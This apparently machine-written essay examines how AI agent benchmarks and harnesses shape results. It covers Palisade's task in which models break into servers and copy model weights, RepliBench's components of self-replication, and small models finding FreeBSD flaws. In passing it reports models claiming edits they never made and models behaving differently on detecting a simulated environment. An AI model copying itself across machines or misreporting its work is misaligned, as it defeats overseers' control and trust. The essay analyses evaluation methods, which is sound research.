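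Qwen3.6-27B also finished more often than Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has more than four times as many parameters, but the difference could be due to chance. Combining the two models' Wilson intervals puts the 27B model anywhere from 4 points behind to 31 points ahead. If the observed rates of 33% and 19% were the true ones, the researchers would have needed about 150 runs of each model, three times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

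Air and colleagues write that the 27B model "matches" GPT-5.4, since both finished 33% of their runs. That claim is also imprecise, because the true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction.

### Early stages and finished jobs

A test of only the first stage would have ranked these models differently. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B broke in more often than Qwen3.6-27B (81% of runs against 58%) but finished less often (13% against 33%). After breaking in, the 27B model finished 57% of the time and the 35B model 16%. The differences in break-in rate and finish rate are each barely large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. But ten models make 45 pairs, and a few would differ this much by chance, so the reversal needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

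The commercial models provide firmer evidence. All six broke in during at least 90% of their runs, so the first stage hardly distinguishes them, but the share of runs that ended with a working copy ranged from 0% to 81% depending on the model. GPT-5 broke in 45 times and copied the files 20 times but never got the copied model running. Opus 4.5 broke in every time and copied the files in 32 of 37 runs, but most of those 32 runs failed in the last steps.

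Partial credit would not have solved the problem. If a benchmark awarded a third of a point for each of the three stages in the table, GPT-5 would score 46% and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B 34%, even though the 122B model finished nine runs and GPT-5 finished none.

Some benchmarks test the parts of a job separately. *RepliBench*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, divides an AI system's ability to copy itself across the internet into four capabilities: obtaining the model's files, installing them on other machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access. It tests these with 20 groups of tasks. The best of the seven models had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the groups, and on 9 when only the hardest versions were counted.

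The chance of completing a whole job is much lower than those figures may suggest. If ten independent attempts give a 50% chance of at least one success, each attempt succeeds about 7% of the time. An agent that had to complete four parts of that difficulty in a row, with one attempt at each, would succeed about once in 50,000 tries.

The institute argues that a model that can't do every part of a job probably can't do the whole job, but that passing every part does not guarantee success at the whole. Component tests are therefore better at ruling out a capability than at establishing it. They also share some problems with whole-job tests. The institute observed models that reported finishing a task without having taken any action, much as Granite 4.2 3B reported edits it never made, and models that refused to continue after detecting that the environment was simulated.

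Even ruling out a capability requires that the parts tested are necessary and that the models tried their best. If an agent can reach the goal by a route the test designers did not include, failure on one of those parts proves little.

### The results beside index values and coding scores

The Epoch index values below are from Epoch AI. The Artificial Analysis values are from that company's *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), which uses the version of its index current in April 2026. The coding scores are for SWE-bench Verified and come from a model card by Qwen, Alibaba's model team, except the score for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is also Alibaba's own figure but is quoted from *Gemma 4 vs Qwen3.5* by the blogger msf. A dash means the model was not run on that test.

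| Model | Published scores | Couch's task | Palisade's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Epoch 156.2; Artificial Analysis 57 | 5 of 10 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Epoch 155.6 | – | 29 of 36 |
| GPT-5 | Epoch 150.0; Artificial Analysis 42 | – | 0 of 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Epoch 149.6; SWE-bench Verified 80.9% | – | 6 of 37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SWE-bench Verified 77.2% | – | 16 of 48 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified 73.4% | – | 4 of 31 |
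| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Artificial Analysis 42 | – | 9 of 47 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Epoch 144.1; Artificial Analysis 37; SWE-bench Verified 69.2% | 9 of 10 | 0 of 25 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Artificial Analysis 31 | 9 of 10 | – |
| gpt-oss-20B | Artificial Analysis about 24 | 0 of 10 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | Epoch 137.5 | 8 of 10 | – |

The two models at the top, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, are the clearest case against relying on an index to predict performance on this task. They are less than one point apart on the Epoch index, and their uncertainty ranges are nearly the same (153.7 to 163.8 for GPT-5.4 and 152.3 to 163.1 for Opus 4.6). But when Palisade gave both the same harness and the same model to copy, Opus 4.6 finished 81% of its runs and GPT-5.4 finished 33%.

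The index tracked success rates better within each company's own series. The three Claude models, with index values of 143.1, 149.6 and 155.6, finished 6%, 16% and 81% of their runs. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, both at about 150, finished none, and GPT-5.4 finished a third. A higher value went with a higher success rate, but not in proportion. Claude's two steps on the index were about the same size, 6.5 and 5.9 points. The success rate rose by 10 percentage points with the first step, which could be chance, and by 65 with the second.

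At similar index values, the Claude models finished more often than OpenAI's. Opus 4.5 finished 6 of 37 runs and GPT-5 none of 47, a gap too large to attribute to chance. This fits Epoch AI's earlier finding that Claude models do better on agent tests than expected from their other scores. However, this comparison covers only one task, and the harness may have suited one company's models better.

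The three smaller Qwen models rank in the same order on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified (77.2%, 73.4% and 69.2%) as on Palisade's task (33%, 13% and 0%). But Opus 4.5, which has the highest coding score in the table, finished only 16% of its runs.

Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are the best pair for comparing coding scores, since they come from the same company and ran in the same harness. The success rate on Palisade's task rose from 16% with Opus 4.5 to 81% with Opus 4.6, but the SWE-bench Verified score probably did not rise. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on that benchmark, which was still the best result when OpenAI published its audit in February 2026, shortly after the release of Opus 4.6.

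These coding scores have their own weaknesses. Alibaba Cloud says in its announcement, *Qwen3.6-27B*, that it tested the model in an internal harness, so buyers may get different results in their own. The audits of SWE-bench Verified also make a difference of a few points hard to interpret.

Models with the same index total can also differ in the abilities a task needs. Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3.5-122B-A10B a score of 42, the same as GPT-5 on its medium reasoning setting, yet the Qwen model finished 19% of its runs and GPT-5 finished none. Results for a smaller model from the same family, Qwen3.5-27B, which also scored 42, suggest why. It scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's combined measure of agent tests, where GPT-5 scored 46. On a test of factual knowledge that penalises false answers, it scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. Artificial Analysis notes that factual recall benefits from a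 larger number of parameters. Weak factual recall lowers a small model's total but hardly matters for a job that consists mostly of using tools.

Missing values make such comparisons harder for small models than for large ones. Epoch AI says its coverage of smaller models is "spottier" because it prioritizes testing the leading ones. The value for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is for a version hosted by Alibaba, which may perform differently from the compressed copies people run on laptops. According to Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*, the hosted version ranked 28th of 165 models at release and later fell to 106th of 248.

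GPT-5.4's result on Couch's task is weaker evidence against the indices than it appears. Artificial Analysis scored the model at 57 with extensive reasoning, while Couch ran it at the lowest reasoning setting. Without GPT-5.4, the results on his task agree fairly well with the indices. Of the local models that Artificial Analysis has scored, the one at 24 failed every time, and those at 31 and 37 nearly always succeeded.

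### One model, two opposite results

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B finished Couch's task in nine of ten attempts and Palisade's in none of 25. The intervals, 60% to 98% and 0% to 13%, are far apart, and neither result would have predicted the other. In Palisade's laboratory, the model broke in nine times but never found the files it was supposed to copy.

Part of the reason is that Palisade's task is longer. Couch's task needs a search, a few edits and perhaps some corrections, while Palisade's needs a long series of different actions. Air and colleagues report that many runs failed in the later steps because the record of the work exceeded what the model could read, or because copying the files took too long.

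Results can also change between jobs of similar length. Gemma 4 26B-A4B did as well as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on Couch's task. Qwen had the better published scores, but Gemma was more consistent in msf's own tests, which used the programming language Go and compressed models. It passed 14 of 15 attempts at an easier test but scored only 4.0 out of 10 on a harder one.

The consultancy EPAM rated the same Gemma model much less favourably, giving it 1 out of 3 on the first coding task and 0 on the second. The model repeated itself, reported bugs that did not exist and edited unrelated files. The best local model in that comparison, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, handled the first two tasks well but produced faulty code on the third. These trials were informal and had few runs, so they cannot rank the models, but they show that nine successes in ten on one simple code change is a poor guide to other programming work.

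The same caution applies to repeats of the harder job. Palisade also ran Qwen3.5-122B-A10B against servers with other weaknesses, starting from machines that earlier agents had set up. It finished 10 of 114 runs (9%) in one series and 6 of 94 (6%) in another, compared with 19% in the first series. A reader who saw only the 6% result would have thought the model much closer to GPT-5.

### What else differed between the models

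Palisade's comparison of small models with commercial ones has several weaknesses that more runs would not cure.

Anthropic and OpenAI have not released the parameters of the six commercial models in this test, so those models had to install a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose files take up about 119 gigabytes. The smaller Qwen models copied themselves, which meant moving much less data. Slow copying was a common cause of failure, so Qwen3.6-27B may have had an easier job than GPT-5 or the 122B model.

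Refusals also affect the results. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82, but Opus 4.6 refused in only 4 of 40. Leaving these runs out makes sense for measuring ability, because a model that declines a job has not shown that it can't do it. For predicting what a model will do when someone gives it the job, they belong in the total:

| Model | Success rate without refusals | Success rate with refusals |
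|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 73% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 19% | 7% |

With refusals included, the 27B model is clearly ahead of the 122B model, but much of that lead reflects willingness to attempt the task rather than skill. Excluding refusals may also distort the comparison of ability, because the researchers worded the task in several ways. If a model refused some wordings more than others, its remaining runs have a different mix of wordings than another model's.

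The harnesses also differed, with one for the 122B model, a second for the smaller Qwen models and a third for the commercial models. The commercial models did the whole job in one session. The Qwen models could hold less context, so the first agent had to start a second one to do the installation. This gave the second agent a fresh context but added a step that could fail.

That extra step accounts for most of the difference between the two Qwen models. After breaking in, the 27B model started the second agent in 27 of 28 runs, and the 122B model in only 15 of 30. Once the second agent was running, the two models finished at about the same rate, 16 of 27 runs (59%) for the 27B model and 9 of 15 (60%) for the 122B model. If the harness had started the second agent automatically, the larger model might have finished at least as often as the smaller one, since it broke in slightly more frequently.

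## How much of a result belongs to the harness and the setup

Palisade's harness, not the task itself, added the extra step that stopped half of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's successful break-ins. Changing the harness, the budget or the task description can affect an agent's score as much as replacing the model.

### One model, two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, first had about 500 members of the public play the games. A model's score depends on whether it finishes and how many actions it needs compared with those players.

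On the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both scores came from the same games, but the harnesses differed in what they let the model remember. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from earlier moves and condenses the record when it gets too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

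ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
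| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At the same effort, Astra scores higher with the adapter than in the standard harness, by 36 percentage points at the maximum setting, 45 at high and 80 at low. Effort greatly affects the score in the standard harness but has little effect with the adapter. Even with reasoning turned off, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter than its best score without it, and at lower cost.

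OpenAI had found the same effect in its previous model two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

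Astra's 62.7% score is for comparing models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Astra's 99.9% score is closer to what a customer would get, because OpenAI uses the same memory features in its own products.

A common harness does not affect all models equally. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that deletes that reasoning puts them in an unfamiliar situation. A model that had learned to rely on written notes might lose less performance. If adapters instead let each company's model use that company's own memory features, a comparison between companies also measures the quality of those features.

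The same problem may affect other published results. OpenAI advises developers to use its Responses API, the newer of its two interfaces for sending requests to a model. Rabanser and colleagues used the older one for the OpenAI models in their reliability study. Those models might have done better with the newer interface, but nobody has measured the difference.

### Dividing a difference between model and harness

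Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that ARC Prize had recorded for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's from the adapter, and admits that it had published the same comparison.

The difference between those two scores is 92 points. With both models in the standard harness it is 55 points, so one could credit the model with 55 and the change of harness and effort setting with the other 37. But this division depends on which change is counted first. If Sol scored 60% with the adapter, for example, counting the harness first would credit it with 52 points and the better model with 40.

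An evaluator comparing two models and two harnesses therefore needs to test all four combinations. Even then, if a harness helps one model more than the other, the harness's share of the result has no single value. The evaluator can instead report how much switching harnesses changes each model's score.

### Harness, cost and effort on nine benchmarks

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons on a larger scale. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks of web browsing, programming, scientific work and customer service, making 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000. Earlier work had tested four or more of these models in the same harness on only two of the benchmarks. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so its findings about harnesses are more useful today than its rankings.

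Researchers ran two harnesses, BrowserUse and SeeAct, on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark that asks agents to carry out tasks on websites. Claude models did better with BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so an evaluator who tried only one harness would have unintentionally favoured one of the companies.

GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 to run on this benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4 with BrowserUse cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Both the model and the harness changed, so it is unclear from these figures which of them caused the ninefold difference in cost.

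Harnesses built for one kind of task usually score higher than a general-purpose one. The specialised harness was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and in 11 of 12 on a small selection of SWE-bench tasks. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24. A firm that wants an agent for one frequent job may therefore gain from building a harness for it, but the resulting score will be weak evidence of how well the model does other work.

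More reasoning did not reliably help either. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher effort setting gave the same or lower accuracy. The study's abstract overstates this by saying that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, since the 21 include ties. For the Claude models, "high" effort also meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. Astra, by contrast, gained 45 points between low and maximum effort in ARC Prize's standard harness, so the benefit of more reasoning depends on the model, the task and the harness.

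Some of the agents' failures had little to do with the models. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the logs from three benchmarks and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In about 40% of failed attempts, the agent met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file, though this did not necessarily cause the failure. AssistantBench's instructions were to leave the answer blank if the agent could not find the information, but the harness's instructions were to write something and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models then explained why they had no answer, and the grader counted the explanation as a wrong answer.

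A faulty harness can also raise scores. One harness that came with τ-bench showed the agent worked examples, some of which were problems from the test. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they discarded the results.

### An 8-billion-parameter model with guardrails

A harness can also catch a model's mistakes before they end the job. *Forge* (Zambelli, 2026), a conference demonstration from Texas Instruments, describes free software that does this for small models on ordinary computers. With Forge, a model with 8 billion parameters completed 99% of its test runs. The same model scored about 53% without Forge, according to *Show HN*, Zambelli's post on the forum Hacker News.

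Forge's "guardrails" are checks that do not depend on the job. If the model writes a tool call in the wrong format, Forge tries to recover the intended call and, if necessary, prompts the model to retry. It also keeps the model from skipping steps the developer marked as required, helps it recover from errors, and condenses the record before the computer runs out of memory. According to Zambelli's documentation for *forge* (2026), models of this size cannot reliably choose between replying in text and calling a tool. Forge's proxy server therefore provides a tool for sending replies, so the model can always call a tool.

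These checks address several of the failures in Couch's trials, where small models described an edit without making it or gave the tools malformed inputs. Fixing such failures requires little knowledge of the job, so it is reasonable to do it in software. The exception is the optional list of required steps, because a developer who writes one has done part of the planning for the model.

Zambelli ran nine scenarios 50 times each, in which a model called tools, interpreted the results and decided what to do next. If a scenario had five steps that succeeded independently, a 53% completion rate would mean that each step succeeded about 88% of the time, and a 99% rate would mean about 99.8%. Catching a modest number of errors at each step can therefore greatly increase how often the whole job is completed.

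The 8B model with Forge also outscored leading commercial models without it, which completed 49% to 87% of their runs. But this comparison favors the 8B model. When the commercial models used Forge too, they and the 8B model scored within one percentage point of each other. Nearly all the models then scored close to 100%, so the test could no longer show which was better.

The scenarios may also have favored the guardrails. Without them, every model scored 0% on error recovery, which Zambelli attributes to the missing software rather than the models. If error recovery was one of nine equally weighted scenarios, no model could have scored above 89% without Forge, and the best commercial result was already close to that limit.

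A later and harder set of 26 scenarios separates models better. The best small-model setup, which again used a model with 8 billion parameters, scored 86.5% overall and 76% on the eight hardest scenarios. Zambelli wrote both Forge and its tests, so a trial on somebody else's tasks would be stronger evidence. However, the code is public, so others can repeat his tests.

Zambelli also found that the same model, with identical parameters, scored 0% when run with one program and 78% with another. A small model's score of zero may therefore come from the software that runs it, so a buyer should try a second program before rejecting the model.

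### Small models and the flaw in FreeBSD

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. It gave access only to selected organisations. One of the flaws it showcased had gone unnoticed for 17 years in FreeBSD, an operating system.

Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, argued that the ability to find such flaws was much less exclusive than the announcement suggested. Fort founded AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding and repairing security flaws. He gave eight models the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, with some explanation of its role, and asked them to assess its security. Each model got one request and no tools. All eight found the flaw, including gpt-oss-20B, which uses 3.6 billion parameters per token.

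This same model failed all ten of Couch's trials because it could not use its tools properly. Fort's test required no tools, so the two results do not conflict. The model could do one step of a security researcher's job when somebody else had done the earlier steps.

Critics replied that choosing the code had been most of the work. FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the system, has roughly 35,000 files, and Fort chose one function because he already knew it contained a flaw. He acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on how well the models would do in an unaided search. He also argues that a good harness would divide a large program into similar pieces anyway. It would, but if nobody knew where the flaw was, the harness would have to give the models thousands of pieces without a flaw along with the one that has it.

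False alarms then become as important as detections. If a model wrongly reported a serious flaw in 1% of 35,000 files, it would produce 350 false alarms. Fort's first FreeBSD test could not measure false alarms, because a model that called every piece of code unsafe would also have scored eight out of eight.

A reader soon found that gpt-oss-20B still reported the flaw after FreeBSD's developers had repaired it. Fort then gave six models both versions of the function, three times each. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version. Only gpt-oss-120B was right every time. Three models, including gpt-oss-20B, gave the same answer for both versions in every run, so a developer could not have used their answers to determine whether the code was safe.

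The result also depended on which flaw the models had to find. Fort tested them on a second, subtler flaw from Anthropic's announcement, in the operating system OpenBSD. Only one of the eight models explained it fully, although the request included a hint about what to consider.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* tested models on the OpenBSD flaw eight times each, with less guidance. Semgrep, which sells software that scans code for flaws, first gave them the whole file. None produced a completely correct finding. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the flaw in all eight runs. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-plus pointed to the right function every time, but only once made it the main finding and named at least one of the conditions that cause the flaw.

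The models, including leading ones, did much better when Semgrep gave them single functions instead of whole files. GPT-5.4 identified the right function in all eight runs, and in six of them it also identified two of the three conditions. Opus 4.6 identified the function in seven runs but gave a correct answer in only one. Even the whole-file test was easier than a real search, because Semgrep had already chosen the file.

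### Searching without knowing the answer

Fort's next experiment, described in *System Over Model*, addressed the main objection with a scanner that examines every file in a program separately. A cheap model summarises what the file does, looks for flaws, then reviews its findings over several rounds. It can search the rest of the program for a piece of text, but it does not run code or choose where to look next.

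He first checked the scanner on the file with the known FreeBSD flaw, which has 1,653 lines. Six models had three runs each on the original file and three on the repaired one. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it after the repair in only one of 18. Three of these models had also taken the single-function test:

| Model | Found the flaw: function alone | Found the flaw: scanner on file | False alarm after repair: function alone | False alarm after repair: scanner on file |
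|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

With three runs each, the individual figures are very uncertain. But the pattern is what one would expect from a review stage, which removes false alarms and sometimes correct findings too. The last column counts only reports of the known flaw, so a model could still have raised false alarms about other parts of the file.

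Fort then ran the scanner with OpenAI's small gpt-5.4-nano on all of the roughly 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. He ranked them by the scanner's confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants. Several were real errors that nobody had reported, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one. The security team was still investigating another, about 26 years old, when Fort published.

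This answers the objection that small models can find flaws only when someone shows them where to look. It does not show that gpt-5.4-nano can do a security researcher's job alone, because software divided the program and supplied the questions, and people and stronger tools picked out the real errors. Together, the experiments cost less than $100 in model fees, not counting the reviewers' time.

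Fort also reports that the scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 flaws he tried it on, all of which AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used security program. He gave detailed results for the flaw it detected most reliably. Some of the flaws were not detected by any model.

### The same search on two local models

In *System Over Model, Tested*, a security trainer who writes as clearbluejar repeated the search with two models that run on a single consumer graphics card. The trainer ran Fort's scanner on about 50 files from the part of FreeBSD that contained the known flaw. Both models had found the flaw easily when the scanner examined only the right file, but both missed it in the first run over all the files.

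Google's Gemma 4 31B missed the flaw at the scanning stage because it reported a safety check that the code did not contain. gpt-oss-20B found the flaw, but the scanner dropped the finding because the model's verdict was uncertain in two of three review rounds. Someone who stopped there would have concluded that neither model was good enough.

clearbluejar then repeated the stage at which each model had lost the flaw. Gemma found it in 17 of 17 further scans, and gpt-oss-20B kept it in 11 of 14 further reviews. The first result for Gemma had been bad luck. These are not success rates for the whole search, though, because each repeat covered one stage and concerned a flaw whose location was already known.

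Repeating the runs did not solve the problem of false alarms. Gemma's first run produced 30 findings. clearbluejar checked them all against the code and found only one real error, which was not the flaw he was looking for. He added a stage in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach the code in question. This cut Gemma's list from 30 findings to 5, and a similar list from gpt-oss-20B from 21 to 4.

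The new stage kept the known flaw in all five trials, but clearbluejar had to supply that flaw separately because it was not among Gemma's 30 findings. A full test would run the improved scanner many times from the beginning on code whose flaws the tester doesn't know.

Results from large models also vary between runs. Tenable, also a security company, reports in *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* that the number of flaws Mythos Preview found and the severity it assigned them varied by up to 30% between runs. A single scan is therefore weak evidence about either kind of model, particularly when it finds nothing.

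### Listing the help before giving the credit

Nearly everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in it. Anthropic sells access to models and emphasised what its model could do. AISLE sells a system built around models and concluded that the system matters more than the model. clearbluejar teaches a course on building such systems, and Semgrep sells a scanner. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* later reported a big gap between models alone and models in custom harnesses, and one of those harnesses was Semgrep's own product. Semgrep also graded Mythos by a different method from the other entries. These interests are a reason to check how much each test left for the model to do, though they don't make the results false.

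| Test | What the model received | What people or other software did |
|---|---|---|
| Fort, single function | The function with the flaw and some context | Chose the function, knowing the answer |
| Semgrep, whole file | The file with the flaw | Chose the file, knowing the answer |
| Fort, whole kernel | Every file, one at a time | Divided the work, asked set questions, ranked the findings and checked the best 30 to 40 |
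| clearbluejar, 50 files | Every file in one part of the kernel | Chose that part, divided the work and checked the findings |

Mythos also had help. Fort notes that Anthropic's harness first had the model rate each file by how likely it was to contain a flaw, then started it on the files it rated most likely. The model made these ratings without knowing where the flaws were, so it did more of the job than any model did in Fort's first test.

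Anyone who credits a model with completing a task should state which steps people or software did for it. For example, when a person gave gpt-oss-20B the right function, the model recognised the flaw that Mythos had found, but it also reported a flaw in that function after the repair. Saying only that a model with 3.6 billion active parameters found the same flaw as Mythos is true but misleading.

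Help from software counts differently from help that depends on knowing the answer. A buyer can install Forge or Fort's scanner and get the same help on her own job, but she can't count on having someone who already knows which of 35,000 files matters. In her own trial, she should use the harness she intends to keep and record every time someone steps in. If the agent succeeds only with that person's help, its cost includes their time.

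## Tests built to resemble real work

A buyer without time to run her own trial can look for a benchmark whose tasks resemble her work, but the best-known ones offer little unless she needs a programmer. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides computer-based work into 55 fields. SWE-bench covers five of them, and 16 major earlier benchmarks together have no tasks in 13. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) names management and law as highly digital fields that agent benchmarks neglect.

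In newer benchmarks, every model gets the same tasks and must produce a finished piece of work in a cluttered folder or a simulated office. The best scores on four of these benchmarks are 3%, 12%, 24% and 62.5%. The benchmarks differ in both task difficulty and what counts as success, so the scores mean little without the scoring rules.

### Human and automatic graders

GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, covers 44 occupations. Its tasks take an experienced professional seven hours on average. A human expert compares the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and the main score is how often the expert prefers the model's work.

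GDPval-AA uses the same tasks, but Artificial Analysis has a panel of language models compare the work of two AI models. It converts the results into an Elo rating on a scale that sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, at 1600. The rating ranks models against each other but doesn't show whether any of them is better or worse than a professional, whereas OpenAI's win rate measures how often an expert prefers the model's work to a person's.

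Human graders are also imperfect. According to the business site Under30CEO, the research firm SemiAnalysis objects that the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two documents would agree 50% of the time. If the experts are equally accurate and their errors are independent, 71% agreement means that each picks the better document about 82% of the time. Averaging over many comparisons removes much of this noise from a model's score, but one verdict is weak evidence about an individual document.

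Both kinds of grading also favor the better of two documents, even if it contains a mistake that makes it useless. GDPval's requests include every detail the model needs, whereas an employee often has to find those details first.

### Office projects with thousands of files

In June, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduced a benchmark in which finding the details is a large part of the work. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks across four simulated projects, each several weeks long, in areas such as data science and corporate strategy. A task might require a financial model or a board presentation. The projects come with nearly 2,000 files, including exports of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, and some of the files contradict each other.

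The graders check each piece of work against a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it uses the right evidence and reaches the right conclusion. They also compare the quality of its analysis and presentation with that of another model's work. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rating at launch, but it met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks.

That figure is compatible with fairly good work. If each task had ten criteria and a model met each one 70% of the time, independently, it would meet all ten on 2.8% of tasks. The 3% figure also does not distinguish between missed criteria that may be trivial to fix and those that could make the project fail. On 31 of the tasks, however, no model met even half of the criteria.

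The stronger models passed about 55% of the checks that required only information from the request, but about 40% of those that required information from five or more files. Weaker models often overlooked files or delivered nothing usable. Stronger ones usually delivered something but missed requirements, including some that appeared only in the source files. A few models also neglected to look at their own work. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview inspected images of its documents about 0.1 times per task on average, compared with 21 times for Fable 5.

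AA-Briefcase is easier than a real project in one respect. Each task is a separate run that doesn't carry over the model's output from earlier weeks, so a wrong forecast in week one can't spoil the budget in week three. The 3% is therefore a success rate for single deliverables, and the rate for whole projects would probably be lower.

### Finished projects and partial credit

*Agents' Last Exam* contains 1,490 tasks, and more than 250 experts contributed to it. Sun and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, asked professionals for projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. One task is to rebuild a computer game with a particular program so that the grading software can compare its maps and characters with the original. The researchers tested agents on the roughly 150 tasks they have made public. The agent has five hours and works on a virtual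 computer with the profession's own software.

Programs do most of the grading. Some results, such as video clips, can only be judged by a language model, which answers narrow yes-or-no questions about them. Many tasks also have a condition that the work must meet to earn any points. If an agent's instructions for a milling machine would make the tool collide with something, the agent scores zero, even if the finished part would have been precise.

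The researchers publish both the share of tasks with full credit and the average score with partial credit. Here are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two harnesses, OpenAI's own Codex and ALE-Claw, a simple one that the researchers built:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Codex: full credit | Codex: average score | ALE-Claw: full credit | ALE-Claw: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% | 32.8% | 67.4% |
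| Middle | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% | 23.6% | 41.1% |
| Hardest | 38 | 0% | 11.2% | 2.6% | 12.8% |

Codex finished more of the easiest tasks, while ALE-Claw had the higher average score on them. These differences are small, and ALE-Claw's 2.6% on the hardest tasks represents a single task. The gap between the share of tasks finished and the average score matters more. For Codex on the easiest tasks, it is nearly 27 percentage points.

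Codex did best, earning full credit on 24.0% of all tasks. On the hardest tasks, the average across all systems was below 1%. These figures come from a revised version of the paper. In July, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported figures from an earlier version, which were 26.2% for Codex overall and an average of 2.6% on the hardest tasks. Codex's own result on the hardest tasks was 8.6% in that version and is zero in the revised one, so citations of this benchmark need to state the version, as citations of an index do.

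More time would not have helped much, since only 3.8% of runs reached the five-hour limit. Sun and colleagues attributed about three quarters of the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents often wrote a quick script where a professional would have used specialised software. A third of the public tasks call mainly for programs with a graphical interface, which the agents seldom used.

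The same results show that the gain from upgrading a model can depend on the harness it runs in. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the share of completed tasks from 7.2% to 24.0% in Codex, but only from 20.5% to 21.1% in another harness, OpenClaw. A firm that upgrades on the strength of a benchmark may therefore see little improvement if its own harness differs from the one tested.

### Refusals and equal weights

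SemiAnalysis released its own test, GDPx, on 2 November 2026. It covers 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and finance, and 14 specialist companies supplied the tasks. Under30CEO describes one finance task in which a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent must find the facts in about 2,000 files. The usual time limit is eight hours. Each score is the average success rate over three attempts, and every field has the same weight.

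Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, gives the leading results:

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | $51.41 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 |
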